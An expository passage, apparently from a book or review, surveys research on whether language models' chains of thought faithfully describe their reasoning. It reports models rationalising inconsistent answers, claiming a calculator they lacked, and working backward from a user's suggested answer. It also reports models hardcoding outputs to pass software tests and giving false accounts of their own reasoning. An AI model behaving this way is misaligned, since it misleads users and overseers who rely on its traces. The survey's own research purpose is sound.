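One objection to all of these experiments is that few people put false metadata in their questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no cause and asked models pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", with each question in a separate conversation. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes, so a model that regularly gives the same answer to both questions is responding to something other than the facts.

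For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the published example, it correctly argued that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model was finding arguments for "no".

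Arcuschin and colleagues collected 10 responses to each question in 4,834 such pairs, and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. For the river and the salt flat, it was 99% and 37%.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned toward yes or toward no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it did worse on had the answer that went against this lean.

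GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of the 15 models, at 13.49%. DeepSeek R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking had 0.04%, or two pairs. Claude's rate rose slightly when it was allowed a much longer trace, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no where it had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit.

These figures are not comparable with the mention rates. The denominator in a hint test contains only answers that the hint changed, while here it contains every pair of questions, most of which the models had no trouble with. A low rate also doesn't mean that nearly all traces are complete, because the test finds a lean only if it is strong enough to produce wrong answers repeatedly. A model that leans toward yes will correctly answer questions whose answer is yes, and the results won't show that the lean contributed.

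Ambiguous questions can produce the same effect, and earlier versions of the study, with weaker filters, found rates of 3.2% to 19.6%. The wording may also affect which facts a model recalls. If a model recalls the wrong release date for a film under one wording and the right one under the other, both traces could accurately show how it reached its answers. Among the models with enough cases to compare, a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change in the style of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues think the facts change too conveniently for recall to explain it. Their suspicion is reasonable, but wording could also affect recall in a patterned way. The strongest cases, a median of 18%, are those in which the model cited the same facts both times but argued from them differently.

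### What an omission shows

Zaman and Srivastava, who object that an omission makes a trace incomplete and not false, ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed in every setting. They then asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it if it had more chances. For each question they collected many traces that had switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of *n* such traces mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces does so is:

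$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint came from a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90% for one model with 16 traces but stayed below 50% for the other two. More traces made little difference for hints in metadata or hints that marked the suggested option with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava think the first result suggests that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

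This seems to be the weakest part of their case. If 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, the formula gives an 84% chance that at least one of 16 traces will mention it, but a user normally sees only one trace, which has a 10% chance of mentioning it. The percentage would rise with the number of traces in the same way if the other 90 were fabrications. So the measure shows whether a model ever mentions a hint, but not what happens in the traces that don't.

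*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives a plausible account of how a trace could omit a hint and otherwise be accurate. Writing a trace involves many small choices, such as which fact to mention or which option to examine first, and a hint could slightly influence several of them. The model would then actually use each step it wrote, and the trace would leave out only why the model chose those steps over others. Such a trace would resemble the protocol of a shopper who talks about the smoothness of a pair of stockings when the order of the stockings affected which pair seemed smooth.

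Newell and Simon's one-sided test would not have counted such omissions as failures, because it did not require the student to mention everything the program did. A hint test works in the other direction, starting from an influence the experimenter knows about and looking for it in the report. A trace could pass either test and fail the other, so a low mention rate doesn't contradict the kind of match Newell and Simon were looking for.

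Omitting the hint does matter if the reader wants to know why the model gave this answer and not another. A complete enough explanation should help the reader predict what would happen if the circumstances changed. Someone who believed the trace about fish and cancer would wrongly expect the model to choose fish even without the hint. The trace might describe real steps and still be a bad explanation for this purpose.

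The defense that traces are incomplete also covers only what they leave out. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, a competition problem about which positive whole numbers *n* allow solutions to 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*. The model tried one set of values for *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that careful examination ruled out every *n* from 2 upward. No such examination appears in the trace. The conclusion was right, and the network may have had some unwritten basis for it, but the reader has no evidence that the examination took place.

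METR's experiments are better evidence for traces, because they vary how much a model needs to write. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how confidently each model could work out a clue's answer without writing. One clue, a fake note about a software change, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin filler text. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. By contrast, the three clues METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that every model could use them without writing.

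METR looked at 21,272 runs in which the model needed to write to use the clue. In only three did the trace plausibly omit both the clue and the main steps of working it out. This suggests that many omissions in other hint experiments occurred because the hints were easy, and that a model is much less able to leave out a calculation it needs to do in writing.

But the standard was looser than in the other tests. A trace passed if it showed the steps, even if it misdescribed where they came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the trace attributes multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream and then correctly completes the sum in the clue, which counts as faithful. When METR instead required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even when the clues were complex. So the result is good evidence that the work appears in the trace, but much weaker evidence that the trace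 explains why the model did it. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to follow the clues consistently, which may have made them more open about using them.

For some purposes, a reader may not need the trace to acknowledge the clue. METR gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did nearly as well on the simplest clues, which the traces often did not mention. These results may partly reflect the choice of problems. The runs with clues used problems that the solver could not otherwise do, while the runs without clues used problems that it had solved at least once, so a right answer with no convincing derivation already suggested that the solver had used a clue. Detection would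 be harder if a clue changed the solver's answer to a problem that it could also solve without one.

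## Experiments that alter the trace and watch the answer

An experimenter can test whether a model used its written reasoning to reach its answer by changing the trace and letting the model answer from the new version. Hint tests don't show this. Such changes are easy to make with a language model, but Newell and Simon could not have replaced a sentence their student had already spoken and had him carry on as though he had said the new one.

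Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed four such changes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and others have since added a fifth, inserting new reasoning. The table shows all five applied to the triangle with legs of 5 and 12, where the trace gives a hypotenuse of 13 and the model answers 30.

| Change | In the triangle example | Result that would indicate causal use |
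|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | Stop after the first line and ask for the answer | The model no longer answers 30 |
| Insert a mistake | Write 15 instead of 13 | The model answers 32 |
| Paraphrase | Reword every line but keep the numbers | The answer stays at 30, provided that other changes alter it |
| Replace with filler | Put dots in place of every line | The model no longer answers 30 |
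| Insert new reasoning | Add "I should leave out the hypotenuse" | The model answers 17 |

Inserting a mistake can give especially clear evidence because the mistake implies a particular answer, in this case 32, whereas missing or odd text might change an answer simply by disrupting the network. We learn little from paraphrasing alone. If rewording changes the answer, the wording might carry information that a reader would miss. If the answer stays the same, the model may be using the meaning of the trace or ignoring the trace. Filler can also be compared with no trace at all, and a model that does better with dots must benefit from them even though they contain no reasoning.

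### How reliance varied with the task and the model

Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. Its traces were mostly three to six sentences long, and the researchers cut each one short after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued the trace from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

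The scores for cuts and mistakes in the next table run from 0 to 1. They are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the trace was altered.

| Task | Cuts | Mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
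| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. It changed the answer second most often on the logic questions, but raised accuracy there by only one point, presumably because it turned nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

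Strings of dots did not raise accuracy, and rewording the traces hardly lowered it. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the gains did not come from extra computation alone or from information hidden in the phrasing. They then measured how often models of different sizes gave the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

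Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar patterns in some other families of models, but traced part of them to small models that favor a particular letter. A model that nearly always picks (A) will usually give the same answer with and without a trace. To adjust for this, they divided the share of questions on which a model's two answers matched by the share on which it picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. Suppose two models both give matching answers 80% of the time. A model that also repeats its letter 80% of the time after shuffling scores 1, and its preference for a letter could explain all the matches. A model that repeats its letter only 25% of the time scores 3.2.

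After this correction, the score closely tracked accuracy. A straight line accounted for 74% of the variation, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues doubt that such a score measures faithfulness, and they seem right. A model that can solve a problem with or without a trace will give the same right answer both times. Similarly, someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 will also get 144 when working it out on paper, and may still be relying on the written steps. Matching answers suggest that the model didn't need a trace, but it may still have used the one it wrote.

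### Long traces and the point where the answer settles

Current models write much longer traces. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues cut the traces of three open models after every sentence and checked the answer at each point. They left out problems that a model could solve without a trace. The model usually settled on its final answer at a single sentence. For Gemma 4 that sentence often came after 13–23% of the trace, and for gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After that the answer hardly changed, although the models often went on to question and recheck it.

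They also altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by small amounts. The model kept its answer 95% of the time when they altered numbers after the decisive sentence, and 61% of the time when they altered numbers up to that point. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the altered endings followed an intact beginning that was already enough to produce the answer, and the altered beginnings had no ending in which the model could recover.

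Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they have little or no effect on the answer. That fairly describes the original traces, but it doesn't show that the steps were useless. A check that finds no error doesn't change the answer, but it might have if there had been an error. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed.

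Another problem with cutting a trace is that the answer usually appears near the end. If the last line gives the perimeter as 30, deleting it may change the answer just because the model would have copied it. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, object more generally that cuts and mistakes change the information in a trace as well as disrupting the reasoning. They instead shuffle the lines and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. When they used this measure as an extra reward to train a small model, its traces acknowledged hints 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Rewards based on cuts and mistakes led to less informative traces and less self-correction. But shuffling tests only whether the order of the lines matters. A model that could find the 13 in any position would still be using the trace, but shuffling might not change its answer.

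*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a transformer's accuracy on "maximally serial" tasks depends entirely on the content of its trace. Replacing the trace with text that a short computation can produce from the question alone reduces any transformer's accuracy to the task's ceiling, however its developers trained it. The theorem does not cover easy problems such as the triangle.

### The route through the trace and the route around it

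Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, and distinguish the route *P* → *C* → *A* from the shortcut *P* → *A*. They require three properties of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: a reader of the trace alone could tell what the answer will be. Formally, *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the trace, is low.
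- Completeness: once a reader has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing that would help predict the answer. Formally, *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace could be sufficient and complete even if the network did not use it, because both properties concern what someone could predict from the text. Establishing that the trace was necessary to the answer requires an experiment.

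A trace can be complete in this sense without mentioning every factor that decided the answer. In the example of the textbook that gives 32 cm, the trace never mentions the textbook but still has all three properties. Anyone who reads the trace can predict 32 without seeing the prompt, and correcting the hypotenuse in the trace changes the answer.

To test whether a model used its trace to reach its answer, Zaman and Srivastava replace each trace that failed a hint test with three dots. If the answer changes, they count the trace as faithful. A changed answer is reasonable evidence that the model used the trace, but the trace still leaves out the hint.

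Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the trace to another model and calculating that model's uncertainty about the answer. For the other two properties, they block the network's access to the prompt or to the trace while it produces the answer, and measure how much the answer's probabilities change. They also calculate, without blocking anything, how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the network's representation of each token, and then what share of that sensitivity comes from the prompt and what share from the trace.

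They checked these measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The measures based on uncertainty and sensitivity ranked the two models in the expected order, but the measure of necessity that blocks the trace reversed it. This is a weak check, since any measure has an even chance of ordering two models correctly by luck. A model can also acknowledge a hint without using the trace to reach its answer, so the reversed order may not mean the measure is flawed.

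Jia and colleagues' training experiments are more informative. They trained small models on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. The researchers then changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace to see which affected the answer more. As ordinary training went on, the guess in the prompt had a growing effect on the answer.

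One alternative lets only the tokens in the trace directly affect updates to the network. This made the model mention the guess much more often and rely less on the copy in the prompt. In a separate task, models learned to pass visible software tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. The same method made them mention the hardcoding in their traces far more often, but did not stop them from doing it.

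### Inserted reasons that models do not report

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added reasoning to the trace instead of removing it. They chose 50 requests for lists that nearly always include a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They began the model's trace with a decision to leave the item out, and gave a reason that was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name). Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

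| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item included, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item included, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Item included, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

This is strong evidence that the trace affects the answer, since the requests were identical and only the traces differed. But the inserted text contained a decision as well as a reason, and the decision may have caused most of the effect. For Qwen3-235B, giving hatred of humans as the reason had almost the same effect as giving a concern about pseudoscience. The experiment shows that models carry out decisions stated in their traces, but not that they depend on the arguments there.

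When asked about the omission, the models usually gave some other reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Many people in Maier's experiment also credited something other than the hint that had helped them. But they had no transcript of their thoughts to consult, whereas at least one model's reply described the inserted passage in its "private" thinking.

Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report asking the question after all 30,000 responses with an insertion, including those that still contained the item. With the plausible reason inserted, R1 left the item out of only about 56% of its responses, so its disclosure rate among those could be as high as 63%. This correction barely changes the rates for the extreme reason. Training to avoid offensive statements may explain part of the gap in disclosure between the two reasons, because it could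 keep a model from repeating that it hates humans even if the model can report what its trace contained.

### Traces that help without describing the solution

Dots did not help the model that Lanham and colleagues tested, but they do help some others. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small model on a problem called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum (so 2 + 3 + 5 counts as zero). With 12 strings, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to chance, and 100% of the time when dots came first.

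Dots can help because the network computes something at every token. At each dot, the network can add a different pair of strings and then check whether a third string cancels the sum. This works for steps that can run in parallel, but not for a long chain in which each step needs the previous result. Training the model to use the dots was also hard. It worked when half of the training examples included written-out sums of pairs, but not when the model trained on dots alone or alongside more natural step-by-step solutions.

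Large models can now benefit from filler without any such training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, numbers in order or the alphabet between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks, and V3 improved by only three points when it had to recall two facts and add them. Brauer and colleagues also cite Greenblatt's finding that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that combine three facts. The 2023 finding that filler does not help, which was true of one model on some tasks, therefore does not apply to language models in general.

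Traces can also help a model when they belong to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models saw only solutions, some also saw a correct record of a standard search algorithm solving the maze, and others saw the solution with a record from a different maze.

| Training data | Same type of maze | A different type, with long corridors | A cave-like type |
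|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The models trained on traces from other mazes never wrote a valid trace, even when they found the right path. With a different set of training mazes, they reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the models trained on correct traces. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the models trained on correct traces to 89.1%, while the share of their right answers that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

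*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) also describes models that did better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. It counts Dualformer, another maze-solving model, as evidence too, because its developers deleted steps from the training traces. Dualformer is weaker evidence, since the remaining steps were still accurate.

This does not happen on every task. On Puduppully and colleagues' word problems, models trained on traces from other problems did no better than a model that wrote no trace, possibly because the problems are chains of arithmetic in which each step needs the previous result. The maze experiments also do not show whether the benefit came from writing a trace while solving the maze or from what the model had learned about mazes during training.

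Even so, these results show how an answer can depend on a trace that does not describe how the model reached it. Suppose an experimenter deletes one of the invalid maze traces and the model can no longer find the path. The answer depended on the trace, but the search in the trace does not fit the maze, so it cannot be how the network found the path. The network may have used some feature of the tokens that a reader would not notice, or just the extra computation that the tokens allowed.

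Inserting a mistake in the triangle trace would rule out some of these possibilities. If the model answers 32 after the 13 is changed to 15, the network evidently used the number much as a reader would. But when it wrote the original trace, it might have recalled the 13 from memory rather than squaring the legs and adding the squares as the trace describes.

### What edits can miss

An edited trace is text the model would probably not have written, so a changed answer may be a reaction to unfamiliar text. Lanham and colleagues suggest that this is why long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models that someone might have altered their traces and asked whether this had happened. The models did only modestly better than chance, even when half of the trace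 was missing. This makes it less likely that they deliberately change their answers when they notice an edit, but unfamiliar text could still affect a model that cannot report noticing it.

Models may also correct mistakes in the trace. If the model writes that the 15 should be 13, the answer stays at 30 and the test counts the trace as unused, although the model could hardly have corrected the number without using the trace. If the model carries on with 13 and never mentions the 15, the unchanged answer is better evidence that it did not use that line. An experimenter therefore has to read what the model wrote after the mistake as well as the answer.

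Redundant steps can look useless when an experimenter removes them one at a time. Suppose a trace finds a side length of 13 by Pythagoras's theorem and then confirms it from a list of well-known right triangles. Deleting either line leaves the 13 in the other, but deleting both might change the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) compared several changes to single steps and found that deleting a step and paraphrasing it had highly correlated effects. Redundancy could explain part of this, since losing a step matters little if its content also appears elsewhere. Experimenters can remove steps in groups, but they cannot try every group. A 50-step trace has 1,225 pairs of steps and about a quadrillion possible groups.

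## Measurements inside the network

Changing a trace can show that the answer depends on the trace, but not how the network used it. To learn that, researchers have to examine the activations, which they mostly do in two ways. A *probe* tests the activations for one chosen piece of information, such as the answer the model will give. An *attribution graph* maps the network's steps from a prompt to the next token.

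### Reading an answer with a probe

A probe is a simple formula that an investigator fits to a network's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one to test whether models have an answer before they write any reasoning. They gave five small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They recorded the activations at the last token before the trace began, then sorted 500 questions by the answer the model eventually gave. For each group they calculated the average activations, μ, and subtracted one average from the other:

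$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If they average (3, 1) before a "yes" and (1, 1) before a "no", then *w* is (2, 0), and only the first number helps to tell the answers apart. For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations point in the direction of *w*. The more closely they do, the more likely the answer is to be "yes".

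Cox and colleagues tested the probes on 500 other questions for each task. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores were 0.99 or higher for questions about anachronisms, but 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Writing a trace raised the accuracy of one model, Gemma 2 9B, by 24 percentage points on logical deduction and by less than one on anachronisms. It makes sense that the answer is harder to read in advance when the model needs to write a trace to find it.

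A probe can also find information that the network never uses. The usual check is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected. Cox and colleagues added multiples of *w* to the activations while the model wrote. Any large disturbance might change an answer by damaging the network, so they also tried adding a random vector of the same size. In every case, adding *w* flipped the answers more often than adding the random vector. The traces changed too, and one included the false statement that Lionel Messi is a basketball player in support of the new answer.

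The intervention shows that *w* can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence about when the model settles on that answer. Cox and colleagues added *w* only to tokens after the prompt, so it could have changed the trace, which then changed the answer. An answer that a probe can read in advance may also change later. When Cox and colleagues gave the models misleading traces for the anachronism questions, every model changed its answer more than half the time. In a reasoning model they also tested, neither *w* nor a random direction flipped many answers.

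### Mapping steps with an attribution graph

Probes can only find what an investigator has thought to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method meant to find steps nobody had guessed. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024.

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are hard to label. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with a substitute for the network, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained the substitute to approximate the neurons' behavior using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. A researcher can work out what many of the features mean by looking at the texts that activate them. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the next token.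 They then discard the weak connections and group features with related meanings to produce the attribution graph.

Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips the Texas step.

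The graph describes the substitute, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real network. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Dreyfus objected that Newell and Simon had no independent evidence for their student's unreported steps. The swap provides some independent evidence for the Texas step, which the model never wrote down, because it could have failed to produce the capital of California.

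Some of the other checks are less independent. The method holds activations in the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees that some of the effects there will match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and treat changes in the model's output as the most important test. They also labeled and grouped the features before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

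### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to trace how Claude adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. The graph has two main parallel paths. In the path for approximate size, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

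When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1.

This reply is an explanation given on request, not a reasoning trace. The model had written only "95" before it was asked to explain, so the reply could not have helped it find the answer. The reply most resembles the accounts in Nisbett and Wilson's interviews, in which people gave plausible but wrong explanations of what they had just done. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, its explanations need not match how it adds.

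The model also uses the last-digit path outside arithmetic problems. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

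Finding a carry in the activations would not by itself have shown that the model's explanation was correct. A network that represents the final digits 6 and 9 already contains the information needed to work out that their sum is more than 9. A probe might therefore detect a carry even if no later step uses one.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, ran into this problem with Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could read the carries, so Dalton tried to change them by swapping activations between pairs of problems, chosen so that a new carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. For instance, making the network carry a 1 into the tens column of 34 + 52 should change its answer from 86 to 96. One of two swapping methods produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs for the fully trained model, and the other never did.

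These failures show that a successful probe isn't enough to establish that the network performs a step. The network may still use carries, because Dalton might have intervened in the wrong place or the information might be spread across the network. The trace's written statements about carries had a clearer effect. In the fully trained model, blocking the network's access to them disturbed its later predictions more than blocking statements chosen at random.

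### Three pieces of written reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three calculations that Claude wrote out before answering. These are more relevant to reasoning traces than the explanation about carrying the 1.

In the first case, the problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that the network computed the square root of 64, which is 8, and used it to write 0.8, as the trace described.

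The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not calculate directly. The trace included a claim that the model had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a real calculation in the graph and concluded that the model was guessing. This conclusion is less certain than the first, because the graph leaves out part of what the network does.

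In the third case, the model got the cosine problem again, but the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. A later step in the trace multiplied the cosine by 5, so the network divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.) The network therefore calculated the cosine from the user's suggested answer, although the trace shows the answer being calculated from the cosine. This is a real version of the invented textbook example, where the network gets the 15 by subtracting the triangle's legs from 32.

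Two tests support this account of the third case. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. Changing the answer the user suggested changed the trace, which reliably ended at the new answer. In the square-root problem, by contrast, the model always reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though its output sometimes expressed doubt along the way.

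The third case clearly fails process match, but it may pass causal use. After writing 0.8, the model could have multiplied it by 5 to get 4, as the trace describes.

Three cases are too few to show how often each kind of trace occurs. Lindsey and colleagues chose them because the method worked and they already had a good idea of what they would find. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small part of what happens. The graphs also took the network's attention patterns as given. Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one token to another, so the graph could not explain why the model used the user's suggestion. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns within the graphs.

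### How early the answer settles

Tracing every step of a long trace in this way would be very laborious. It is easier to measure when the final answer becomes readable in the activations and compare this with when it becomes clear from the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this by predicting the final answer from the first part of a trace in three ways:

- A probe reads the activations from all the tokens written so far.
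- The experimenter cuts the trace short and makes the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and reports which answer it points to, if any.

If the first two methods can predict the answer long before the third can, the trace reads as if the question were still open when the model could already answer it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond contains hard graduate-level science questions.

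On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified this by measuring how much the rise in accuracy over the trace differed between the probe and the reader.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
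| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means the two rose at about the same rate, though the probe could still be ahead throughout. The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

For an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to option B before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. For another question, about a line of Python code, the probe's prediction and the trace both favored at first the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

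This method also gives some evidence about remarks like R1-Zero's "aha moment". In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Realizations, reconsiderations and changes of course occurred 0.020 times per step in these traces, compared with 0.045 in the others. This suggests that such remarks often accompany real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues write that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading, but these figures don't support that stronger claim. Shifts in the reading tended to come before the remark in some settings and after it in others, and some settings showed no pattern.

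When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's performance on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the performance, with half the tokens. So even on hard questions, R1 wrote much of its text after the answer was fairly predictable.

But a predictable answer can still change if the model later finds a mistake. The high chances of success that Du and colleagues measured before the first step also do not show that an answer was already settled.

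Scalena and colleagues, who cut traces short to find the point where the answer settles, give reasons to think that the text before this point is more than a performance. In many traces, gpt-oss-20b first favored a different answer, with an average probability of 0.69, before switching to its final one. Traces with such temporary answers were more than twice as long as those without them. The same temporary answers also tended to recur when the model attempted a problem again, which would be odd if they were only a performance.

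Scalena and colleagues disagree with Boppana and colleagues about difficulty, finding that the timing depends more on the model family than on how hard the question is. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of questions, because Scalena and colleagues left out problems that a model could solve without a trace, and early answers should be most common on those.

### Nine models on seven benchmarks

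*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations with the text at every step of the trace, in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers took the activations at the end of each step and applied the network's final stage, which turns activations into probabilities for the next token. If the right answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the right answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far.

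In a ten-step trace, the right answer might pass 0.3 at the third step but first appear in the text at the eighth. The two readings would then disagree on steps three through seven and agree on the other five, so the agreement would be 50%. The average agreement across all models and benchmarks was 61.9%. The benchmark averages in the next table come from the nine models' individual scores.

| Benchmark | Kind of problem | Average agreement | Range across models |
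|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science | 78% | 70–81% |
| BBH, shuffled objects | Keeping track of swaps | 75% | 51–90% |
| BBH, logical deduction | Putting objects in order | 72% | 49–87% |
| PrOntoQA | Symbolic logic | 68% | 50–91% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 61% | 53–74% |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 52% | 13–92% |
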